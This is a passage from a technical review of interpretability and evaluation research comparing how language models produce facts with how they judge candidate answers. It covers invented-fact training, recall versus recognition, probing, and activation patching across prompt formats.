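In the last phase, the researchers trained the models on sentences containing new answers to the same questions. When asked open-ended questions, the models switched to the new answer. But they could still accept the old answer as well as the new one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

This is harder for simple retrieve-and-compare to explain, because the model now has a definite answer with which to compare the old one. Suppose the validator retrieves one cure each time, the new one with probability p and the old one otherwise. It always accepts a candidate that matches and mistakenly accepts one that doesn't with probability e. Then

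P(accept new) + P(accept old) = [p + (1 − p) · e] + [(1 − p) + p · e] = 1 + e.

Random switching between the two cures can therefore make the model accept each of them some of the time, but not both most of the time. If it accepted each in 90% of cases, e would have to be 0.8, meaning the model would accept four out of five candidates that did not match what it had retrieved. Accuracy on the controls hardly changed during the update, which is evidence against the model being that lenient in general, at least for real diseases.

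More elaborate versions of the hypothesis are still possible. The old cure's appearance in the prompt might cause the network to retrieve it, so the comparison would find a match. Or the network might retrieve several answers and accept a candidate that matches any of them. Neither version assumes that the validator retrieves the same single answer as the generator.

Accepting both cures might not be a mistake, since a disease can have two cures and none of the new sentences said that the old fact had become false. A person who read about one drug and later about another might well name the second when asked and still accept the first. The result would be more informative for questions that allow only one answer, such as the year of a person's birth, or after training on sentences like "Hoibalbali no longer cures the disease".

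The training settings may matter too. Davidson and colleagues halved the learning rate for the updates because changing the model less at each training step preserved its performance on the control questions. Larger updates might have removed the old association along with some unrelated knowledge.

### One store with two decision rules

A single store for producing and judging facts could explain the results across all three phases. Suppose each answer in that store has an association strength with the question. The generator gives the answer with the greatest strength. The validator makes an association check, accepting any candidate whose strength is above a threshold. The table uses made-up strengths and a threshold of 0.3. The rival is the strongest other answer, which is a wrong guess at first and the new cure after the update.

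| Stage | Strength of Hoibalbali | Strength of rival | Open answer | Verdict on Hoibalbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.5 | Rival | No |
| Early in training | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rival | Yes |
| Late in training | 0.9 | 0.5 | Hoibalbali | Yes |
| After training on unrelated facts | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rival | Yes |
| After an update instead | 0.6 | 0.9 | Rival (the new cure) | Yes |

The model produces Hoibalbali only when it scores higher than every other answer, but the validator accepts it at any score of at least 0.3. The validator therefore starts accepting Hoibalbali before the model starts producing it, and can keep accepting it after the model has stopped producing it. After the update, the new cure also scores above the threshold, so the validator accepts both.

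The order in which the abilities appear depends on the validator's threshold. If the threshold were 0.7, Hoibalbali would become the open answer as soon as its strength passed 0.5, while the validator was still rejecting it. The model with a 50% cutoff rejected its own answer of Sydney for the same reason. The strengths in the table aren't probabilities, which have to add up to 1. If they were, a model with a cutoff above 0.5 could never accept two competing answers.

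The one-store account makes a prediction that the malaria controls can't test. Early in training, the rival has a strength of 0.5, so the validator should accept the model's own wrong guess as well as Hoibalbali. Accepting two answers would then be normal whenever a fact is half learned, and an update would only make this double acceptance easier to notice. Simple retrieve-and-compare predicts that the model will accept its own guess but reject Hoibalbali.

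Davidson and colleagues conclude that verification and generation are distinct capabilities rather than two sides of the same underlying competence. That distinction makes sense for measuring a model's reliability, because its score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other. But the evidence does not show that the two rely on separate mechanisms. A separate store for verdicts that learns quickly and forgets slowly would produce these results, but so would the single store in the table.

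Measuring the probability that the generator gives to old answers after an update could help to separate the two accounts. If the generator and the validator share one store, the old answers that the validator still accepts should mostly be ones to which the generator still gives a fairly high probability, even though it no longer ranks them first. This pattern would be less expected with two independent stores. A more direct test would be to weaken one stored association and check whether both the generator and the validator lose it.

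### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also tested six commercial models, three from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family and three from Google's Gemini 3 family, on real facts from 2002 to 2024. They asked for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. For the validator prompts, they made wrong candidate answers by moving the index by up to 2%, changing the teams' scores by one to ten points, or altering two of the five lottery numbers.

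The table shows averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to a low level of reasoning. The last column is (1 + U_G) / 2, the score a model would get if it retrieved the same facts for both kinds of prompt and guessed the rest.

| Model | U_G | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | U_V | Same retrieval plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
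| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For every model except GPT 5.4 nano, U_V is within 0.02 of the score that guessing would produce without any extra knowledge, so the raw gaps of 0.18 to 0.39 are not strong evidence that the models draw on more knowledge when they judge than when they answer. Nano scored below chance on the verdicts and got none of the open questions right, partly because it often refused to answer them.

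Individual cases can still differ from the average. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. That makes U_V 0.84, well above the 0.75 that guessing would give. This is probably because a basketball score can be partly right. A model that remembers only that the home team won easily can't give the exact score, but it can reject one in which the home team lost. The model could therefore be using the same imprecise memory both to produce answers and to judge them.

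Refusals also distort the comparison. Several models declined to answer some of the open questions, especially those about the lottery, but none refused to give a verdict. Since a refusal gets no credit, U_G may understate what these models could retrieve.

Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts relied on surface checks, written out in its reasoning, rather than on retrieval. When asked whether a set of lottery numbers from August 2002 was incorrect, it reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually match the records, and accepted the numbers. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test it, and rejected them.

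When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium, its recall barely changed, with its score on open questions going from 0.30 to 0.31. It accepted 91% of right candidates, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of wrong ones, down from 54%. In the one-store account, this looks like a lower threshold for accepting candidates. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite instead became less likely to accept them.

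To look for double acceptance of real facts, the researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week. The wrong candidates were either random songs from the top ten or songs that had held the same rank a few weeks earlier or later. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of a correct rejection were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random songs.

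That fits an association check, since those songs are linked to that rank. It would also fit retrieve-and-compare if the models sometimes retrieved the wrong week's song. GPT 5.4 confused songs more with those from past weeks, but Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from later weeks, which can't be outdated answers to a question about an earlier week. The chart results are therefore clearer evidence that the models confuse similar facts than that they retain old ones.

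### What an internal measurement could add

Davidson and colleagues measured only outputs and training loss, and they call for studies of the mechanism. Research on edited models suggests that an old answer can remain in the network after a new one has replaced it in the output. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change a fact by rewriting selected MLP weights. They used a small set of edits to train a mask that switches off some of the edited weights, and the mask also restored the original answers for other edited facts. They conclude that the edits redirect attention so that the model does not output the original fact. Ordinary training on new sentences might work differently, but their result makes it plausible that a model can store both answers.

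A model can also retain a fact it no longer gives as an answer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows in a small model that training on new facts can favour the new answers so strongly that the old ones disappear from the output, though the old answers mostly keep their order relative to one another. In the one-store table, the rival would rise while Hoibalbali stayed where it was. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports similar retention in a Qwen3 model. When the model failed every test question about a fact, the fact's sentences typically kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training.

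*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer than the earlier results to showing how a validator uses the information that remains. It measures how strongly a model's internal states indicate that a statement is false. In the original model, this signal averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After training on a particular false fact, it fell to 0.006 for that fact but was still 0.324 for other false facts. Training on a claim can therefore change how the network represents that claim's truth before the readout produces a "Yes" or "No".

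The same measurement on a model that accepts both cures would show whether its internal states mark the old cure as false. If they do, the error occurs when the model turns that signal into a verdict. If they don't, the model probably still stores the old cure as true alongside the new one.

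## Facts a model can recognise but not produce

As the models in Davidson and colleagues' study learned the invented facts, they accepted Hoibalbali as the cure before they could name it. Finished models can likewise fail an open question about a real fact but pick out the right answer when they see it. Researchers describe this in terms borrowed from the study of human memory. *Recall* is producing something from memory, *recognition* is identifying it when it appears, and *familiarity* is the sense of having met it before, which can come without any memory of where or how. People can recognise an answer because seeing it brings back the fact, or only because it feels familiar, so recognition alone is little evidence of the process behind it, and this holds for language models too.

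### Stored facts that an open question misses

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate two causes of factual errors. A model may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have stored it but fail to retrieve it (a lost key). They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the start of the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four open questions. Two were *direct questions*, which follow the order of the source text and ask for the bassist, and two were *reverse questions*,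 which ask for the band.

The model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade of a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and as *known* if it passes all four open questions. The researchers then repeated the open questions with *thinking*, meaning that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers.

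The table gives percentages of all facts for six of the models. Of the encoded facts each model missed without thinking, the last column gives the share it got right with thinking, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but still not known | Share recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
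| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4 |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts. But for about a third of the facts, GPT-5 had encoded the fact and still could not answer all four questions about it directly.

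Some of that gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the tasks were equally hard. The results for each direction are more informative. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that it could answer in at least one direction for about 92% of them. Most of its lost keys were therefore facts it failed on in only one direction.

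Still, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts that it could supply within the passage. Both tasks required the same answer and differed only in the surrounding text. The passage may work as a cue, much as the first token of an answer does in Sok and colleagues' experiments. It could also make the answer easier to guess, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts that are hard to guess from the passage.

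The missing context made the most difference for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. It knew 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

### Questions that run backwards

A model trained on sentences that give one name before another often can't answer a question that gives the second name and asks for the first. This is often called the reversal curse. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but not when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

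Calderon and colleagues found this pattern for open questions in all their models except Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also asked each question in multiple-choice form, with the right answer and three wrong options of the same type. In this form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Neither random guessing nor a preference for one letter explains this. The researchers shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared under each letter twice in the eight attempts, and a model that chose at random would pass fewer than 3% of the questions. But a model that consistently preferred one of the four answers for an irrelevant reason would pass about a quarter of them. Some options were also easy to rule out. For example, the question about the band with three former members of Friends Again offers "Friends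 Again" as an answer.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question contains both names, so the model doesn't need the reverse association. When it processes the option "Love and Money", it can retrieve the band's members, in the same direction as the Wikipedia text, and find that one of them is the Bobby Paterson mentioned in the question. This would also explain why reversing the question didn't make the choice harder, since the model could use the same one-way association both times.

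If that is how it works, the judgment involves retrieval and comparison, but the model retrieves the bassist, whereas an open question would have required it to retrieve the band. The two prompts would use the same stored fact in opposite directions. An association check could also start from the candidate answer, by measuring how strongly "Love and Money" is linked to Paterson without retrieving his name.

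An experiment could test this by blocking what the early layers add to the representation of the candidate's name. If recognition depends on the forward direction, from the band to its bassist, the model should get worse both at choosing "Love and Money" and at naming the bassist when asked directly. If the model has a separate link from Paterson to the band, it should still choose the band.

### What thinking recovers

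Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models trained to think before answering had missed without it, but helped with fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. It also helped most where recall without it was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts is more likely to be right. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find the stored fact. More variety can't explain the results for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because their answers became more consistently correct. It may well explain the results for the larger Gemma 3 models, which were prompted to reason step by step but hadn't been trained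 to think, because they became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

It is less clear which of the other two explanations is right. The researchers favour better access to the stored fact, because each question concerns a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning. But they acknowledge that inference could also work better for stored facts, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack related ones.

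Thinking could also turn recall into recognition. A model that can't recall Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk could list several bands from Manchester and then recognise the right one. That would fit the large gains on reverse questions, but Calderon and colleagues did not test whether the right answer first appears in the written thoughts as one candidate among several. If it does, an open question answered with thinking tests validation as well as generation.

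### When fine-tuning spoils the reply

Some apparent failures of recall happen after the model has retrieved the answer. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They then tested it on general trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for the same facts in open-ended and multiple-choice form. After fine-tuning, the share of open-ended answers that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

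The researchers also looked at how the fine-tuned model ranked the first token of the correct answer. This token stayed near the top, and it ranked first almost as often as before the fine-tuning. The model ranks it from the question alone, since no part of the answer comes before it. The result suggests that the fine-tuned model still started many of its answers correctly and went wrong afterwards.

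Its replies support that reading. On 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not, 77.3% of the wrong replies were wordy or badly formatted. When the researchers put four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model got 90% of the 300 right. The training data paired each answer with an explanation, so the model had probably learned to give explanations where the test required a name. For most of these questions, the loss was at readout, and the fact and its retrieval seem to have survived. Some replies named the wrong person or thing, so readout doesn't account for every failure.

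The high-ranking token is evidence that the weights still hold the fact, or at least enough of it to favour the right start of the answer, since a first token such as "John" fits many people. The stable multiple-choice score suggests that the model can also use this stored information to recognise the answer. The simplest account is that both tasks use the same store, but neither result shows how the model retrieves the information. To answer the open question, it may extract the answer from its representation of the question's subject. When it sees the options, it may instead start from each candidate, or only compare how strongly the candidates are associated with the question.

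Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Recall-Anchored Distillation, which changes the fine-tuning and needs no factual questions or answers. While the model trains on the medical questions, it also reads 10,000 passages of general text in the style of Wikipedia. At each token of a passage's continuation, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next token, p, with those of the original model, q. The extra loss is

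D = average of min(Σ p · log(p / q), 5),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the total loss is the medical loss plus 1.5 · D. The training therefore penalises the model for continuing ordinary text differently from before.

The model scored 65.0% on the full set of open trivia questions originally, 44.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.6% with this penalty, so the repair recovered a little over a third of the loss. Medical accuracy did not fall. Training on the same passages in the usual way, by predicting their actual next tokens, lowered the trivia score to 32.9%. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the repair recovered only 0.4 of the 9.7 points lost. Most of the failures Chen and colleagues analysed concerned the form of the reply, so the recovered points may come largely from shorter and better-formatted answers and are not evidence that the method improves retrieval.

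### Right answers that never come up

Some gaps between recognition and recall are not due to formatting. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade answers by meaning, and still found facts that models could recognise but practically never produce. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model answered each question 1,000 times with random sampling and once with its most likely reply. In 64% of cases, the reference answer was not among these replies, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

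They then scored every candidate in several ways. The first score is the probability of generating the candidate in reply to the question, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second corrects this probability for length. The third uses a validator prompt and is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct. These three scores use only the model's output probabilities. The last score comes from a linear probe, which estimates whether the candidate is correct from the model's internal state after the question and the candidate.

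To compare the scores, Gekhman and colleagues form every possible pair of a right and a wrong candidate for a question and calculate

K = pairs in which the right candidate scores higher / all pairs.

Random scores from either the generator or the validator would give a K of about 0.5. K therefore avoids the problem with comparing open answers and verdicts directly, where guessing raises only the accuracy of the verdicts.

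One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", which was put to Gemma. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
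| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Across all models and kinds of question, the probe had a higher K than any score based on outputs. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best output score was always the probability of "True", so the validator prompt ranked candidates better than the generator did, even without the internal states. Some of that difference may arise because the generator splits its probability between "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", as with the amino acids.

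For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which requires that the model never generated a correct answer in any wording and that the reference answer had a generation probability below 1%.

How surprising this is depends on the number of different wrong answers. With n wrong answers, random scores would rank the right one first on one question in n + 1, or about 2% of the time with 50 wrong answers and 9% with ten. The probe's training makes the result more convincing, though. Its correct examples were the models' most likely replies, and its incorrect ones came from sampling that favours unusual replies. If the probe had learned only to prefer likely answers, it would have ranked answers the models never generated near the bottom.

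Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and say that a model can know an answer perfectly yet fail to generate it. But the probe's input always includes the candidate answer, so a high score for "Volvo Buses" doesn't show that the network had retrieved the name from the question alone. Including the name may have triggered the retrieval, or the probe may be measuring the strength of an association.

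### Why choosing is easier than a lone verdict

The Volvo example also shows how a model can rank answers well and still give poor verdicts. If Gemma accepted every candidate for which "True" had a probability above 0.5, it would accept both Volvo answers but also BMW and BMW Group. With the same cutoff, the probe would reject all six candidates, although it ranks them perfectly.

A choice between two options needs no cutoff, as in the example of Sydney and Melbourne. But it is easier than a lone verdict even if the cutoff is in the best possible place. Suppose the scores of right answers are on average d above those of wrong ones, and that both vary randomly around their averages in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

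accuracy when choosing between a right and a wrong answer = Φ(d / √2)

accuracy of a lone verdict with the best cutoff = Φ(d / 2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 1, the model chooses correctly 76% of the time but gives only 69% correct verdicts. The evidence is equally good in both cases, but the choice uses two samples of it and the verdict only one.

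With four options, the model has to prefer the right answer to three others, and random guessing scores only 25%, so raw accuracy can't be compared with accuracy on yes/no verdicts. A model can also choose by elimination. If it knows the bassists of the three other bands, it can choose Love and Money without having stored anything about Bobby Paterson. A model could therefore do well on multiple choice and poorly on verdicts even if it uses the same retrieval to judge answers and produce them.

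### Whether a familiar name is enough

A model might also recognise an answer simply because the name appeared often in its training data. There is good evidence that language models have an internal signal for familiar names. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. Internal patterns called *features* respond to particular concepts, and those for known entities, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress this circuit and let the model answer. This could also explain some invented answers. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the requested fact about him.

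Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had already found directions for known and unknown entities in other models. They report in *Do I Know This Entity?* that changing a model's internal states along these directions can make it refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes for unknown ones. So the signal that a probe can detect also affects what the model does.

But it mainly affects whether the model answers at all, and even that depends on more than the stored facts. In another analysis on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, telling the model to play a preschool child strengthened features for "I don't know", although it could simplify the square root of 27 without that instruction. Mistaken refusals can't explain much of the recall gap found by Calderon and colleagues, because refusals, off-topic replies and partly correct answers together made up less than 5% of the responses.

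Familiarity could explain recognition only if the more familiar name were also usually the right answer. The options for the bassist of Love and Money include two other founders of the band, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, so it isn't obvious that the most familiar name is the right one. Familiarity could help more on reverse questions, where the right answer is often the title of the Wikipedia page and so is at least famous enough to have one. That might partly explain why nine models did better on the reverse choices. The pattern held when Calderon and colleagues compared people with people and places with places, but this doesn't remove differences in fame. Showing the models the options without the question would reveal how often they choose the right answer anyway.

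The results of Gekhman and colleagues are harder to explain by the familiarity of names, because the model itself generated most of the wrong candidates. BMW, for instance, is surely a more familiar name than Volvo Buses. In that example, the probe could have matched the answer to the word "Volvo" in the question, and shared surnames might help in the same way with questions about spouses. But the probe also beat the output scores on questions about authors and record labels, where such matches should be rarer.

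It remains plausible that the model is familiar with the pair because it has met this author together with this book. Checking for that familiarity is what this report calls an association check, and it needs the stored fact. It is also hard to separate this check from retrieval by manipulating known-entity features, because these features can bring facts with them. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes boosting features specific to Michael Jordan while the small model Gemma 2 2B processed the name of a fictional Michael Batkin. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the model's top prediction. If boosting such features changed a verdict, it might have done so by making the name more familiar or by supplying the fact itself.

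## One fact requested in two open-ended formats

A validator prompt differs from a generator prompt in wording as well as task. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" contains a candidate answer, but it also has a different word order and ending from "The capital of Australia is". A model might process the two prompts differently because of the wording alone. Comparing two open-ended prompts for the same fact tests whether wording can have this effect. If the model retrieves the fact differently for those two, a difference found with a yes/no prompt need not come from verification.

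### A fact that one prompt finds and another misses

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught language models fictional facts and then asked for them in several open formats. They made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained two copies of the small open model Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 of the facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other read the same facts in five formats, including "Capital of A: B." and a question followed by its answer. In the second stage, both copies read identical text that gave the other 1,000 facts only as statements, so any difference in how they retrieve these later facts must come from the first stage.

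The table shows the share of 300 later facts for which each copy generated exactly the right capital, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five formats |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
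| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The statement-only copy completed the training sentence (the declarative prompt) correctly almost every time, so it had learned the facts. But it never gave the right capital when given the list prompt, "- Capital of X:". Training it four times as long on the statements did not help.

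Jang and colleagues also ranked the 2,000 capitals against one another by the probability the model gave each one, to check whether the colon had simply made another kind of word more probable, which would be a readout error. The right capital almost never ranked first after the list prompt, although it nearly always did after the declarative one. So the list prompt left the model unable to distinguish X's capital from the others.

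In the first stage, the model seems to learn something about formats that does not depend on particular facts. Accuracy on the list prompt for capitals still reached 0.900 when the earlier facts were about currencies, and even wrong capitals in the first stage raised it to 0.639. The skill is fairly narrow, though, since the list prompt is just one of the five practised formats with a dash in front. Accuracy stayed low on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised formats.

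For the statement-only copy, the end of the prompt matters most. Changing the colon to "is", which gives "- Capital of X is", raised the score to 0.948, whereas putting 30 unrelated tokens in front of a prompt made little difference. Across 15 prompts ending in "is", average accuracy was 0.02 when only the last token matched the training sentence, 0.42 when the last two matched, 0.59 with three and 0.97 with four.

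### Copying a state from one prompt to the other

To find out what the list prompt lacks, Jang and colleagues used activation patching on the statement-only copy. They copied the residual stream from the last token of the declarative prompt, where the model is about to produce the answer, to the last token of the list prompt. They did this separately at the input to each of layers 0 to 6 of the model's 24 layers, using facts that the model could retrieve with the declarative prompt.

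The next table gives accuracy on the list prompt after patching. Without patching it was 0.000.

| Source of the patched state | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative prompt, same fact | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.779 |
| Declarative prompt, different fact | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.701 |
| "The currency of X is" | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.946 | 0.934 | 0.757 |
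| "The weather today is" | 0.948 | 0.895 | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.018 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the layer 0 column, no layer has acted yet, so the state holds only the last token, and patching it is the same as typing "is" instead of the colon. By layer 6, the state from the weather sentence has almost no effect, while states from prompts that name a country still work about three quarters of the time, so by then the useful information is more than the word "is".

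The second row shows that this information is not the answer itself. The patched state was recorded while the model was processing another country, so it cannot supply the capital of X, yet the model usually names that capital. The capital must therefore come from the rest of the list prompt, where the model has processed the name of X normally. Patching at the last token of the country's name left accuracy at 0.000 in every layer tested, which also suggests that the problem lies at the answer position.

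The success of the currency state is less surprising than it may seem, because the model had learned only one fact about each country in this experiment and had no currency to retrieve by mistake. Using countries for which the model has stored both a capital and a currency would be a harder test of whether the prompt, rather than the patched state, determines which attribute the model retrieves.

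The intervention also works in reverse. Putting the list prompt's state into the declarative prompt lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

Two larger models gave mostly similar results. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy on the list prompt was 0.040 without patching. A state from the same fact raised it to 0.995 at layer 0 and 0.872 at layer 6, a state from a different fact did about equally well, and a random state gave 0.000. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 0.603 on the list prompt without patching. States from the same fact or a different one raised this to at least 0.994 at every layer tested, and even the sentence about the weather gave at least 0.989. The reverse patch lowered Qwen's accuracy on the declarative prompt only from 0.999 to 0.550, so this model seems to have other ways to handle the list format.

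In Qwen, a random state lowered accuracy from 0.603 to 0.000, destroying a retrieval that was partly working. The random control therefore shows only that not every vector works. States from other facts and other sentences are better controls because the network produces them itself.

### The fact is stored but the prompt does not reach it

Both prompts run through the same weights, and a small change at the answer position makes the failing prompt succeed. The model therefore stores the fact, and the list prompt activates enough of it for later layers to use, but a later step of retrieval fails. The patching results are consistent with a failure of the extraction step in Geva and colleagues' sequence, though Jang and colleagues did not identify the attention heads involved.

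How a model learns a fact can create this problem. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues left the training statements unchanged but, while the model learned, shifted its internal state at the answer position towards its states for other formats. They then tested the model without any intervention on "The capital of X:", a format they had not used to calculate the shift. Accuracy rose from 0.024 to 0.943 in Pythia-410M, while random shifts of the same size raised it only to 0.100.

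The model can complete "The capital of X is" but fails on the other prompt, even though neither prompt asks it to verify an answer. If the failing prompt had been a yes/no question about a candidate answer, a researcher might have concluded that verification uses a separate store or mechanism.

The models of Davidson and colleagues accepted Hoibalbali before they could name it. Part of that delay might be due to the question format, because these models too learned their facts only from statements. This is less likely than in Pythia, because they had read paraphrases of each fact and could already follow instructions. Asking them to complete one of the training sentences would have tested this.

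The effect is probably larger in small models trained on invented facts than it would be in other models. Jang and colleagues expect it to depend on what a model already knows about a format, and Qwen's initial advantage on the list prompt supports this. Researchers therefore need to measure the difference between two open-ended prompts in each model.

### Short questions and long ones

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared two open-ended formats using finished models and real facts. For each of 600 topics from Wikipedia, they wrote five short questions, such as when the First Punic War occurred, and one long question covering all five facts. They put both kinds of question to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

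For nearly every model, the short and long answers agreed on 73 to 78% of the facts, which leaves disagreement on about a quarter. "Agreed" here means only that both answers were right or both were wrong. Two different wrong dates count as agreement, and in every model the facts it got wrong both times outnumbered those it got right both times. If a model were right 45% of the time on short questions and 40% on long ones, with no connection between the two, the answers would still agree on

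0.45 · 0.40 + 0.55 · 0.60 = 0.51

of the facts.

Grading errors add some false disagreement between the short and long answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's for 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors are independent, it would grade exactly one of the two answers wrongly for about 12% of the facts, so even a model whose answers were always both right or both wrong would appear inconsistent that often.

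The remaining disagreement may not come from how the model looks up a fact. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, so the length of the task or the text already written seems to affect accuracy. The later questions may also have been harder.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then compared the components that four small Qwen models used for short and long answers. For each token of an answer, they zeroed the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured how much this lowered the token's score. They then built a set of components for each token, adding the most important first, until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. After matching the tokens of the two answers, they measured overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number of distinct components in the two sets.

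The average overlap was 0.316 for facts that a model got right in both formats and 0.272 for facts that it got right in only one. The first figure matters more here because even when a model answers correctly both times, fewer than a third of the components in the combined sets are common to both. Some of that difference must come from the surrounding text and the arbitrary 90% cutoff, since removing a slightly less important component can change a set without changing how the model finds the fact.

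The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from six such measures whether both answers were right or only one was. The 240 pairs of answers were split evenly between the two cases, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier's accuracy was 76% in the detailed results and 78% in the paper's summary. The most useful measure was how similar the rankings of attention heads by importance were in the two formats.

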